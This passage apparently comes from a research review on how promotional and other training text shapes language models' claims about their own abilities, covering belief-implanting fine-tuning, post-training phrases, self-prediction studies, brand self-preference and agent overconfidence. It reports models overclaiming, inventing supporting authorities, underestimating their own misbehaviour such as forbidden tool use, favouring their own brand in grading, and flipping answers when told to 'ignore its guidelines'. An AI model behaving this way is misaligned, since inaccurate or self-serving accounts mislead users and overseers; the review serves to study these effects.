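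These results conflict less than they seem to. In the TechNews experiment, the sources disagreed and the data showed which one to trust. In the cake experiment, all the documents agreed, so the model had no reason to prefer one source to another. Pretraining text about AI falls somewhere in between, because it contains plenty of disagreement but few pages that settle whether a particular product page was accurate. Neither experiment used advertising. A model might have learned from other subjects that claims in sales language are less reliable, but nobody seems to have tested whether this carries over to claims about AI.

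Style may matter more than names. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), models followed misleading information more readily when it looked like a research paper than when it looked like a news report, a blog or a Twitter post. If that still holds, an inflated claim in an academic paper would mislead models more than the same claim in an enthusiast's thread.

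Models are also poor at ignoring bad sources in their prompts. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. When the unreliable source was Reddit, it influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. These models are no longer current, but newer ones may have the same weakness. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with the guess of a predictor that, according to the prompt, was right 25% of the time. The models shifted towards its guess, even though 25% is no better than chance with four options. They did so even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%, which means the guess had to be wrong. In both studies, the models could see a warning in the prompt, and it seems unlikely that models are much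 more discerning about pages they read during training.

### Implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues had much less success teaching a model false claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage. The probability that the model assigned to a false statement before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

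This probably offers little protection against hype. Unlike a false law of gravity, "AI assistants can analyse a spreadsheet" is plausible, and it is true of many assistants, though perhaps not of the one making the claim. Slogans such as "Build anything" are less plausible if taken literally, but a model could learn a milder lesson from them, such as that it should usually agree to try.

A model that holds a false belief can also invent support for it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used synthetic documents to train a model to accept whatever fact appears in a special part of its prompt. The model sometimes made up authorities for the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger say this resembles the behaviour that ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning produces. A model that had absorbed an inflated claim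 about itself might defend it in the same way, for example by citing a nonexistent benchmark result.

### How much text it takes

Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, to implant a fact. A large pretraining corpus may contain billions of tokens of promotional text. But that text is a small fraction of the corpus and covers thousands of products, whereas half of the training documents in the study were about a single fact.

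*Social Priors* is more informative about the effect of small fractions of training data. It uses four sets of documents built from the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI, changing only most users' motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or simply getting a task done. When the exploitation documents made up 1% of the training tokens and the rest was web text, the model endorsed, 64% of the time, the claim that users are mostly exploitative, compared with 13% after training on web text alone.

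The model trained on the full set of exploitation documents saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%. But models' beliefs and actions did not always change together. In a game where players send each other money, models trained on documents about helpful users and models trained on documents about exploitative users expected almost the same return from an AI user with a generous record ($15.2 and $14.9). Those trained on helpful users sent about $8.6, while those trained on exploitative users sent only $3.7. A study that only asks models what they expect could therefore miss a change in what they do, and the same could be true of a study that only asks models to rate their abilities.

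The effects were also fairly specific to the documents' subject. When the researchers applied the same method to Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI, the model endorsed the claim about exploitative users only 8% of the time. So text about an AI's morals may not change what a model claims about its skills.

*Social Priors* and *Believe It or Not* both trained models that had already been post-trained, so neither shows whether the same beliefs would survive post-training if the documents came first. The experiment by Tice and colleagues remains the best guide to that question.

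### From described behaviour to claimed ability

These experiments measured answers in German, type hints, moral choices, and beliefs about cakes and users, but none measured models' claims about their own abilities. The closest is perhaps *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), whose list of beliefs includes being "capable" and "incapable", but it trained models on first-person sentences rather than descriptions of AI.

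The behaviours in these experiments also differ from the abilities in an advertisement. GPT-3 could already write German before it read about Pangolin, and Llama Nemotron could already write type hints. The descriptions affected only when the models did these things. Berglund and colleagues point out that a harder test would use tasks the model had never seen. In their Aardvark example, a model can learn that it should reply with a country's calling code and still not know the code for Zimbabwe.

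A model can learn to claim an ability it doesn't have. For example, a model that reads about assistants booking flights can learn to write "I've booked your flight" without having access to an airline's website. In the Pangolin experiment, small models could recall a description long before they could act on it. Hype might similarly increase what a model says it can do faster than what it can do, which would lead it to overclaim.

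The size of the effect is harder to guess. Tice and colleagues used thousands of documents for each test scenario, and these matched the scenarios closely. Marketing is much vaguer, apart from its sample prompts, so it may have less influence per token.

Post-training could also strengthen behaviour that a model first learned from descriptions. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues took a small model trained on text about Pangolin and trained it further by rewarding its film reviews. Positive reviews earned a small reward, and reviews in German earned a far larger one, although the prompt never mentioned German. The model soon wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A model that had not been trained on the Pangolin text never learned to do this. After the reward training, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Hype could similarly lead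 a model to claim abilities, and post-training could then reinforce those claims if the people who rate its answers prefer assistants that sound capable.

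## How chat training teaches a model to speak about itself

A model starts writing reliably as an assistant only in post-training, so the dialogues used there could shape what it claims it can do far more than their small share of the training text suggests. Šekrst tested the same models at many points in training and counted stock phrases in their training text.

The models came from two small open families, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia trained on the Pile, a corpus that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, trained on newer web text that includes some transcripts. The developers of both families published checkpoints, copies of a model saved during pretraining, and Šekrst tested 66 of them. OLMo 2's developers also released a version trained on example dialogues, a later version trained further on preferred and rejected answers, and the finished assistant.

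Most of the prompts concerned ten statements such as "I am conscious" or "I have feelings". Šekrst phrased each statement in five ways, including as a plain question and as the start of a story in which someone asks a chatbot that question. Each combination produced 25 continuations.

### From describing chatbots to speaking as one

Before post-training, 29% of OLMo 2's continuations referred to an AI in the third person, with phrases like "the chatbot replied". Only 765 of the 40,000 continuations were in the voice of an AI, and 74% of those came from the prompt that began a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a plain question, 0.8% of continuations were in an AI's voice.

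After post-training, OLMo 2 spoke as an AI more often than it mentioned one. At the end of pretraining, it spoke as an AI in about 6 continuations for every 100 in which it mentioned one. In the finished assistant, the ratio was 195 to 100.

Promotional text mostly describes AI in the third person, so it probably teaches a base model to write about capable chatbots. Such a model could write a story about a boastful chatbot without ever boasting about itself. Post-training makes the model speak as the chatbot by default, but it also supplies thousands of examples of how the chatbot talks, and these could replace what the model learned from promotional text.

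### Where the stock phrases come from

Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to learn the usual denials from the web, where chatbot transcripts and articles about chatbots repeat them. This prediction failed, and the phrase counts in the table, given per billion tokens, suggest why. Dolma is similar to the corpus OLMo 2 learned from.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preferred and rejected answers |
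|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "As an AI language model" occurs 742 times in all of Dolma and 1,737 times in the example dialogues, although Dolma is about 4,000 times larger. A developer chose those dialogues, so the model's habit of introducing itself this way comes from that choice.

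"I don't have access" is the phrase in the table closest to a capability claim, and its origin is less clear. It was already common in pretraining text, presumably because people write it about their own files and accounts. The example dialogues contain it about 7 times as often as Dolma does, whereas they contain "as an AI language model" roughly 10,000 times as often. It is even more common in the preferred and rejected answers, but Šekrst counted the two together, so we can't tell whether raters favored answers that contained it.

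In another test, Šekrst gave the models the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of pretraining, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" had 0.1%. After training on the example dialogues, each had about a quarter. The base model was probably completing a common English phrase, but the result reads like an AI reporting a limitation.

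Šekrst counted denials of consciousness and self-introductions, but not positive claims such as "I can search the web", which matter more for the hype hypothesis. The results for denials therefore don't show that capability claims also come almost entirely from post-training.

The models were also very small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's real pretraining corpus. Larger models behave similarly in some ways. Šekrst cites DeTure's finding that denying consciousness was a stable habit across 115 models from more than 25 providers. But that finding doesn't show at which stage the models learned to deny it, and the developers of leading assistants put much more effort into shaping the assistants' character.

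### The effect of the chat format

During post-training, a model learns from dialogues formatted with a chat template, which uses hidden markers to show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst gave the finished OLMo 2 assistant the same prompts as raw text, without the template, much of what it had learned to say about itself disappeared. It spoke as an AI in 5% of continuations, compared with 34% with the template. When asked plainly about its inner life, it affirmed having one in 32% of replies, up from 8% with the template and close to the base model's 30%.

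Post-training apparently left much of the base model's behaviour in place and added new behaviour tied to the assistant's turn. Part of the change may be due to raw text being an unfamiliar format for a chat-trained model. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model could retain inflated claims from pretraining even if it never makes them in ordinary chat.

Such claims might also appear when a user words a request differently. The finished assistant said no in 23 of 25 replies when asked "Are you conscious?", but yes in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. After training on the example dialogues alone, it had said yes to that second prompt only 3 times. The later stages of post-training had made the model deny consciousness more often when asked directly and affirm it more often when told to ignore its guidelines. An evaluator who asks about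 an ability in just one way could easily miss this difference.

The finished assistant also made up human experiences. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river or a jog through a park. A request for a diary entry invites fiction, so counting these as overclaims would be harsh. Like the vending-machine Claude's promise to wear a blazer, they probably come from ordinary writing about people.

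### Training on confident and self-doubting replies

If post-training can teach a model to deny having feelings, it might also teach it to be sure or unsure of its abilities. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* tested something close to this. GPT-4o wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. It wrote about 343 reactions for each belief. The researchers then trained a separate version of each of ten open models on each set. A system prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

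Every version then answered a questionnaire that offered six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. The training had covered only immediate thoughts, so the main analysis used other kinds of question, such as what the person would do next or why something had happened. On average, the trained versions chose the reply that matched their belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than the same models had before training.

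The training also affected what models implied about their knowledge. The researchers took 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added "I don't know" as an option. They compared "incapable" and "capable" versions of three of the models, repeating the training three times for one of them. On questions that both versions got right without the extra option, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" a probability of 10% to 20%, and the "capable" version gave it 3% to 4%. In each comparison, the "incapable" version's probability was about three to six times as high.

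The "incapable" versions could answer these questions correctly, so they were underclaiming. They had not simply copied the phrase, which appeared in only 4 of their training replies.

The comparison doesn't show that "capable" replies cause overclaiming, because the study gives no "I don't know" rate for the untrained models. If an untrained model would have chosen "I don't know" 4% of the time, the "capable" replies had almost no effect and the "incapable" ones caused nearly all of the difference. If it would have done so 10% of the time, the "capable" replies made it noticeably more willing to answer. Even then, being more willing to answer is not overclaiming on questions the model gets right. To find overclaims, the researchers would have to compare the "capable" and untrained versions on questions the model gets wrong.

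The gap between the "incapable" and "capable" versions was about as large across all the questions (7 to 16 percentage points) as on the ones both got right (7 to 17 points), so it must have been similar on the questions that at least one version got wrong. The training seems to have changed how willing the models were to answer in general, without making them better at recognising what they didn't know. One would expect general praise of AI to have the same effect.

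Training on the "capable" replies made models choose "capable" answers on the questionnaire more often than they did before training, and more often than versions trained on neutral reactions to the same events. So confident text can make a model describe itself more confidently, but how much it affects the model's work is less certain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical situations are a poor guide to what it does when it has tools and a real task. They are writing about safety, but their argument seems to apply equally well to claims about ability.

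General positivity may matter as much as claims about competence. On a nine-point scale, "incapable" versions rated their confidence 0.7 to 2.3 points lower than "capable" ones. But "worthless" versions also rated theirs 1.4 to 2.5 points lower than "worthy" ones, although those replies were about a person's worth, not their skill. Positive writing could make a model sound more confident without mentioning any ability. These figures compare a negative version with a positive one, so either could account for the difference.

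Most hype is about somebody else's product, so it matters whether text has to be presented as a model's own words to change how the model describes itself. When the researchers retrained three models on the same sentences presented as the thoughts of a person called Sam, the models' questionnaire answers shifted 75% to 81% as much as they had after training on first-person replies. Presenting the sentences as examples on a therapy worksheet still produced 51% to 61% of the first-person shift. Descriptions of others can therefore affect how a model describes itself, at least when they are the only thing in the fine-tuning data. This result may not extend to product pages, which rarely present a product as having private thoughts.

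### Descriptions inherited from other models

Developers often train a model on example dialogues written by another model. This practice, called distillation, can pass on the other model's habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier correctly identified which of two models wrote an answer 96.5% of the time. After both models had trained on the same generated dialogues, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

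Distillation could also pass on capability claims that were true of the first model but are false of the second. Suppose a model with a search tool writes "I've looked this up" in a dialogue. A second model trained on this dialogue may learn to write the same sentence without having a search tool. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but such training data probably exists. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists tool use and coding among the abilities these companies were trying to copy.

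The most visible self-description that models inherit is a wrong name. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a 2026 survey, asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 8% of the answers gave the wrong name. Around 60% of the models made the mistake at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers, so a small number of models account for most of the errors. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was almost always Claude, and for OLMo's assistants it was usually ChatGPT. Indirect questions designed to mislead models can produce far more errors. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) recorded rates from 0% to 82% across 16 models.

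A model can give the wrong name for itself without having been distilled from another model. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and named DeepSeek as its developer in reply to another. Anthropic probably didn't train Claude on dialogues from both. A simpler explanation is that Chinese web text about AI assistants often concerns those two, which made their names likely answers.

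A commenter on that survey described an even clearer example of the same process. Some models that learned from text written before 2022, and whose example dialogues never gave them a name, say that they are Siri or Alexa. If this is right, it closely parallels the hype hypothesis, because text about commercial products supplied a self-description that post-training had left out. It also suggests a limit to this effect, since developers can supply the self-description themselves. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on July 17, 2026, and in none of 10 three days later, and suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

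The same experiment also tested what else changes along with the name. Seven models were given a one-line system prompt saying they were some other model, and most accepted this readily. Many then changed the knowledge cutoff they reported, the date at which a model's training text ends, to match the new identity. This was a false capability claim, because the prompt had not changed what the models knew. A model that mistakes itself for a newer one could therefore overclaim by repeating accurate facts about the newer model, even if it had never seen exaggerated advertising.

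Models told that they were Claude did not always adopt Claude's other habits. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88% of its honest answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you". Z.ai's GLM 5.2 used such phrases in 12% of its answers by default and in 42% when told that it was Claude. Kimi K3 used them in 11% either way. So we can't assume that a model that takes another's name will also make that model's claims about its abilities, and each kind of claim needs its own test.

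### Disclaimers and outdated descriptions

Trained disclaimers can lead a model to understate its abilities. "I don't have access to current information" is true of a model without a search tool but becomes false once someone connects one. A model that has learned the sentence as a standard reply may keep using it even after it gets a search tool. The tool-search rule in Claude Opus 4.7's system prompt may be meant to counter this habit. Developers also train models to abstain when unsure, and too much of this training also makes models understate their abilities.

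A model's denials of knowledge can also depend on the identity it is given. In the identity experiment, GLM 5.2 gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on six topics that are politically sensitive in China, and to 85% when told it was Claude. In one published transcript, it claimed ignorance after the prompt named a Beijing laboratory as its developer. The model evidently had much of the information, so it was understating its knowledge. The likely cause is a developer's wish to avoid certain subjects, rather than the way web text portrays AI.

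Outdated text in the training corpus is a more direct cause of underclaims. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of mistaken model identity, lists a case in which GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This would make sense if most of the text about OpenAI's models in GPT-4's training data was written before GPT-4 existed.

Later models had a similar gap in self-knowledge. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. A model that can identify its family but not its exact version may rely on descriptions of its predecessors. For example, if GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, an accurate article about GPT-3's limits could lead it to tell a user that it couldn't solve a problem that it could.

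## What models say when asked to describe or rate themselves

A model that overpraises itself could have learned to do so from companies' advertising, from its developer's choices in post-training, or from ordinary human writing, since people tend to speak well of themselves. Developers collect much the same web pages, so advertising should bias all their models towards AI in general or towards the most heavily advertised products. Choices in post-training should make one developer's models differ from another's. A model that learned self-praise from human writing should favour whatever product it identifies itself as, even one that nobody has advertised.

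### Predicting their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar studied how well models predict their own behaviour. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Each of their nine evaluations measured a behaviour under a range of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the model answered multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and the researchers recorded how often it dropped a correct answer in each subject after the user disagreed. They also asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the real rates perfectly, and 0 that there was no such relationship.

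The researchers asked each question both about the model itself and about AI agents in general:

| Information in the prompt | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves had almost no predictive value. Giving a model its own results from other conditions raised the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour to 0.19, but a different model reading the same results did better (0.28). When all the models saw the exact questions, the average of the other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own prediction did. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour,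 and fine-tuning a model on its own record helped only narrowly.

Blandfort and Pawar think models learn the general theory of AI assistants that they apply to themselves from text about AI. Pretraining includes plenty of such text, and no stage of training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This would explain why a model's answers about itself fit other models nearly as well as they fit the model itself.

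But much of the text about AI isn't promotional, and some answers clearly draw on that text. Asked about AI agents in general, one model wrote that "a typical RLHF-tuned assistant will heavily weight the user's confidence" and put the chance of giving in at 100%. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of post-training.) That sounds more like a research paper on sycophancy than a product page. In another evaluation, models could earn more points by choosing an answer they believed was wrong. Given only a description of the evaluation, they overestimated by 31 percentage points how often AI agents in general would do this. They underestimated most other kinds of misbehaviour, so their estimates were neither consistently harsh nor consistently flattering.

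### A flattering shift, but low estimates of accuracy

On the six evaluations that measured harmful behaviour, models estimated a lower rate for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference averaged 15 percentage points when models were given a description and 9 points when they were given the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

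Models' self-ratings can be accurate even when they are flattering. In the evaluation with points for wrong answers, models given a description rated themselves 32 points better than AI agents in general, and their self-estimates were only 2 points too low. But on PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under pressure will use a forbidden tool, they underestimated their own misbehaviour by 42 points.

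Post-training is probably responsible for much of this shift. In follow-up tests on six smaller models, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about AI agents in general. The zeros read like statements of policy ("I would not"), as one would expect from a model that has learned to reject misconduct. The denials grew stronger when the prompt explained that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. A Gemini model's average estimate for itself fell from 75% to zero, and a DeepSeek model's from 44% to 8%. People also deny bad behaviour when asked directly, so the models may have learned some of this from human writing. Advertising is a poor explanation because it rarely discusses whether a product would cheat.

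Only one of the nine evaluations concerned ability. It asked models to predict their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in each subject:

| Information in the prompt | Error in estimates for itself | Error in estimates for AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 8 points too low | 15 points too low |
| The exact test questions | 7 points too high | 5 points too high |

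The first row is evidence against a simple version of the hype hypothesis. If promotional text had given models an inflated view of AI, they should have overestimated how well AI agents do on exams. Old articles about weaker systems could have lowered the estimates. The test itself could also have lowered them, because current models answer most such questions correctly, which leaves more room to guess too low than too high.

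The models still rated themselves above AI agents in general, which fits a tendency toward self-praise. They were overconfident in the second row, but that estimate depends less on training text about AI because a model given the question can start to solve it.

### Optimism about AI as a field

Models describe AI as an industry much more favourably. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five recommendations on questions such as what to study and which sectors to invest in. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. This may be good advice, and the prompts asked for the best options at present, which tends to favour AI.

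The researchers therefore also compared models' estimates with official US records. They matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state and year, and asked each model to estimate the salaries. On average, the models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to the AI version raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the real difference in pay between the matched jobs was 2.7%. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes award, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

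All 11 models deviated from official records in the same direction in both comparisons, as would be expected if the cause were text in all their training data. Hype about AI is an obvious possible cause, but so is accurate news about a few people with enormous AI salaries, which could skew a model's answers about ordinary jobs. Trabelsi and colleagues list public discussion of AI as one possible origin, along with the models' identity as AI assistants and post-training that rewards ambitious-sounding answers, but they did not test any of these.

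This optimism about AI as a lucrative business doesn't seem to extend to what AI can do. Blandfort and Pawar's study included some of the same models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and the models tested underestimated AI agents' accuracy on exams on average.

### Recommending their own brand

An older test, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), measured self-promotion directly. It recorded how often chatbots show six kinds of manipulative behaviour, one of which was brand bias. The researchers wrote prompts meant to provoke each kind, such as a request to rank chatbots, and had language models write more in the same style, for a total of 660. Each chatbot answered every prompt once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then judged whether the answer made the chatbot's own company, model or product seem better in any way.

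| Developer | Models in the results | Answers with brand bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 31% to 64% |
| Google | 3 | 25% to 41% |
| Meta | 1 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 10% to 22% |
| Mistral | 2 | 1% to 8% |

These differences might arise because some developers trained their models to promote themselves, or because some chatbots were more famous than others. ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot when these models came out, so any model might have named it as the best. That answer would count as brand bias from GPT-4 but not from Claude. Mistral was a young company that relatively few web pages mentioned. The Gemini judge was also more lenient than the other two when scoring Gemini's answers for brand bias.

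Familiarity alone can strongly affect what models recommend. In one experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose among ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. Only one had a real brand name, and the models recommended it over the nine invented brands in all 670 trials. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) likewise found that a product page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one, and that rewriting the page to appeal to AI search did not close the gap. Advertising could therefore help a brand just by repeating its name, whatever the ads claim about the product.

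*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models in autumn 2026 for brand recommendations in 42 categories, including AI assistants. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about assistants, compared with 15% for other developers' models. Claude is equally famous whichever model is answering, so fame can't explain the difference. Advertising on the public web can't explain it either, unless Anthropic's models responded to it differently.

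According to Parikh, other developers' models also favour their own assistant, but not their developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and the Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. If Google had trained its models to promote the company, one would expect them to recommend these products more often, so the preference seems closer to self-praise than to salesmanship.

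Parikh also followed three open models through training to see where ordinary brand recommendations come from. Pretraining had already linked some brands to recommendations. One base model continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. Training on example dialogues mostly left the choice between brands unchanged, but training on preferred and rejected answers raised the probability of the brands that models tend to recommend by 11 to 24 percentage points.

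Yet the preference data hardly mentioned these brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers for requests for advice in the relevant categories and found only three where the preferred answer named the favoured brand. One of the models, Tulu 3, moved towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, and GPT-4o had rated the answers in Tulu 3's preference data. Post-training can therefore give a model brand preferences that its developer never chose. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a similar mixture of sources in one of the same models, with some biases largely set in pretraining and others growing at each later stage. Neither study traced where a model's preference for itself begins.

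### Telling a model that it is another model

If a model's self-praise depends on which model it identifies as, changing its name should change what it praises. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested this with a word-association task. The model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "failure", and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. A choice was self-favouring if it matched a pleasant word with the model's own name or an unpleasant word with its rival's. A model with no preference would make self-favouring choices 50% of the time.

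In the companies' own apps, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made self-favouring choices between 87% and 98% of the time. The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, which doesn't add the app's system prompt. The preference vanished. It returned when they added one line telling the model that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when the line said that it was the rival:

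| Identity in the system prompt | Choices favouring GPT over Gemini | Choices favouring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| The rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash followed its assigned identity less completely. It favoured Gemini over GPT 99% of the time when the prompt gave its real name, and 56% of the time when the prompt said it was ChatGPT. The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT, so the effect wasn't just a response to seeing a name.

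Advertising for ChatGPT can't explain these results. If it had taught GPT-4o to favour ChatGPT, the model should have done so without a system prompt, and should not have switched to Gemini or Claude so readily. The researchers also told models that they were Kingo, a fictional AI. The models favoured Kingo and even its supposed maker, Ramp AI, which is also fictional.

When models chose between words such as "me" and "not me", they also linked the pleasant words with "me", even without an assigned identity. This fits a general habit of self-praise but doesn't show where the habit came from. It may come from human writing, or from post-training, which supplies thousands of dialogues in which the "I" is helpful and polite. Running the same test on base models could help separate the two.

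A name's reputation still had some influence. Even when GPT-4o identified as ChatGPT, it linked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with pleasant words more often than it did OpenAI's Sam Altman. When the prompt said it was Gemini, this bias toward Pichai became much stronger.

Assigned identity also affected ratings of products. GPT-4o rated, on a seven-point scale, the safety of a medical chatbot built on either GPT or Gemini. When assigned the ChatGPT identity, it gave the GPT version 4.77 and the Gemini version 4.61. When assigned the Gemini identity, it gave them 4.57 and 5.11 respectively. In 20 of 24 comparisons involving medical chatbots, security software and job candidates who had praised one of the models, the tested models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. Most of the differences were small, but they show that a model's assigned identity can affect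 its judgement of what a product built on it can safely do.

### Favouritism in ordinary advice

A model that gives modest answers about itself might still favour its maker when the user is asking about something else. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by changing a company's name in questions where the name should not matter. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

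The results were similar when a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper arguing that people can make a dull job more meaningful. The paper appeared in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was considering leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as more favourable to leaving when Anthropic was making the offer. Most models almost never mentioned a possible bias, but Claude Fable 5 raised a conflict of interest in more than half of its answers about offers from Anthropic.

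Vendor text in pretraining does not easily explain the split between developers, because Google's marketing is at least as widespread as Anthropic's. A general habit of self-praise should have made Gemini favour Google too. Different choices in post-training explain the split better, whether or not Anthropic intended this effect. Gemini's lean against Google may come partly from ordinary business writing. Some of Gemini's reasoning discussed Google specifically, including the risk that AI search would reduce Google's advertising revenue, and such answers could account for most of the lean. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the companies on these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find Claude's biases.

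Their grading test is the closest to a claim about ability. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write four answers to each question, then labelled the answers as the work of four different models. Two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4), had to pick the best answer, so an unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Codex treated those two labels alike on the proofs but favoured the GPT-4o label on a set of general requests.

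Both agents also favoured answers labelled as the work of more capable models, although the same model had written every answer. Their judgement depended partly on the supposed author's reputation, which they must have learned in training. Promotional text that improves a model's reputation could therefore lead that model to overrate its own work. But neither agent graded answers labelled with its own name, so the test doesn't show whether this happens.

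## Claims about ability and knowledge

Forecasts of success are easier to check than general self-descriptions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked language models how likely they were to know the answer to a question, and found that large models could partly predict which questions they would get right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended this to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. An agent's forecast has to cover the whole sequence of edits, commands and tests, any of which can go wrong.

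### Forecasts with money at stake

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on forecasts of this kind. In the first, on single Python tasks, Llama, GPT and Claude models overestimated their success despite a warning that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Among Claude models, the calibration gap shrank steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, although several of their models discriminated better than most Claude models did.

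In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and declining cost nothing.

Suppose a model states an 80% chance of success when its real chance is 40%. By its own estimate, accepting a contract is worth 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, so it accepts. The contract is actually worth 0.4 × $1 − 0.6 × $1 = −$0.20. Over 100 such contracts, the model would lose about $20 instead of earning the estimated $60, while declining them all would have cost nothing.

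With a reward of R and a penalty of L, accepting a contract pays on average only if the chance of success is above L / (R + L). This threshold is 50% when the reward and penalty are both $1, and 75% if the penalty rises to $3. The same model would still accept at the higher penalty, and would then lose $1.40 per contract on average. Overconfidence does no harm when the stated and true probabilities fall on the same side of the threshold. For example, a model that estimates its chance at 80% when the true chance is 60% is right to accept at a $1 penalty, but not at $3.

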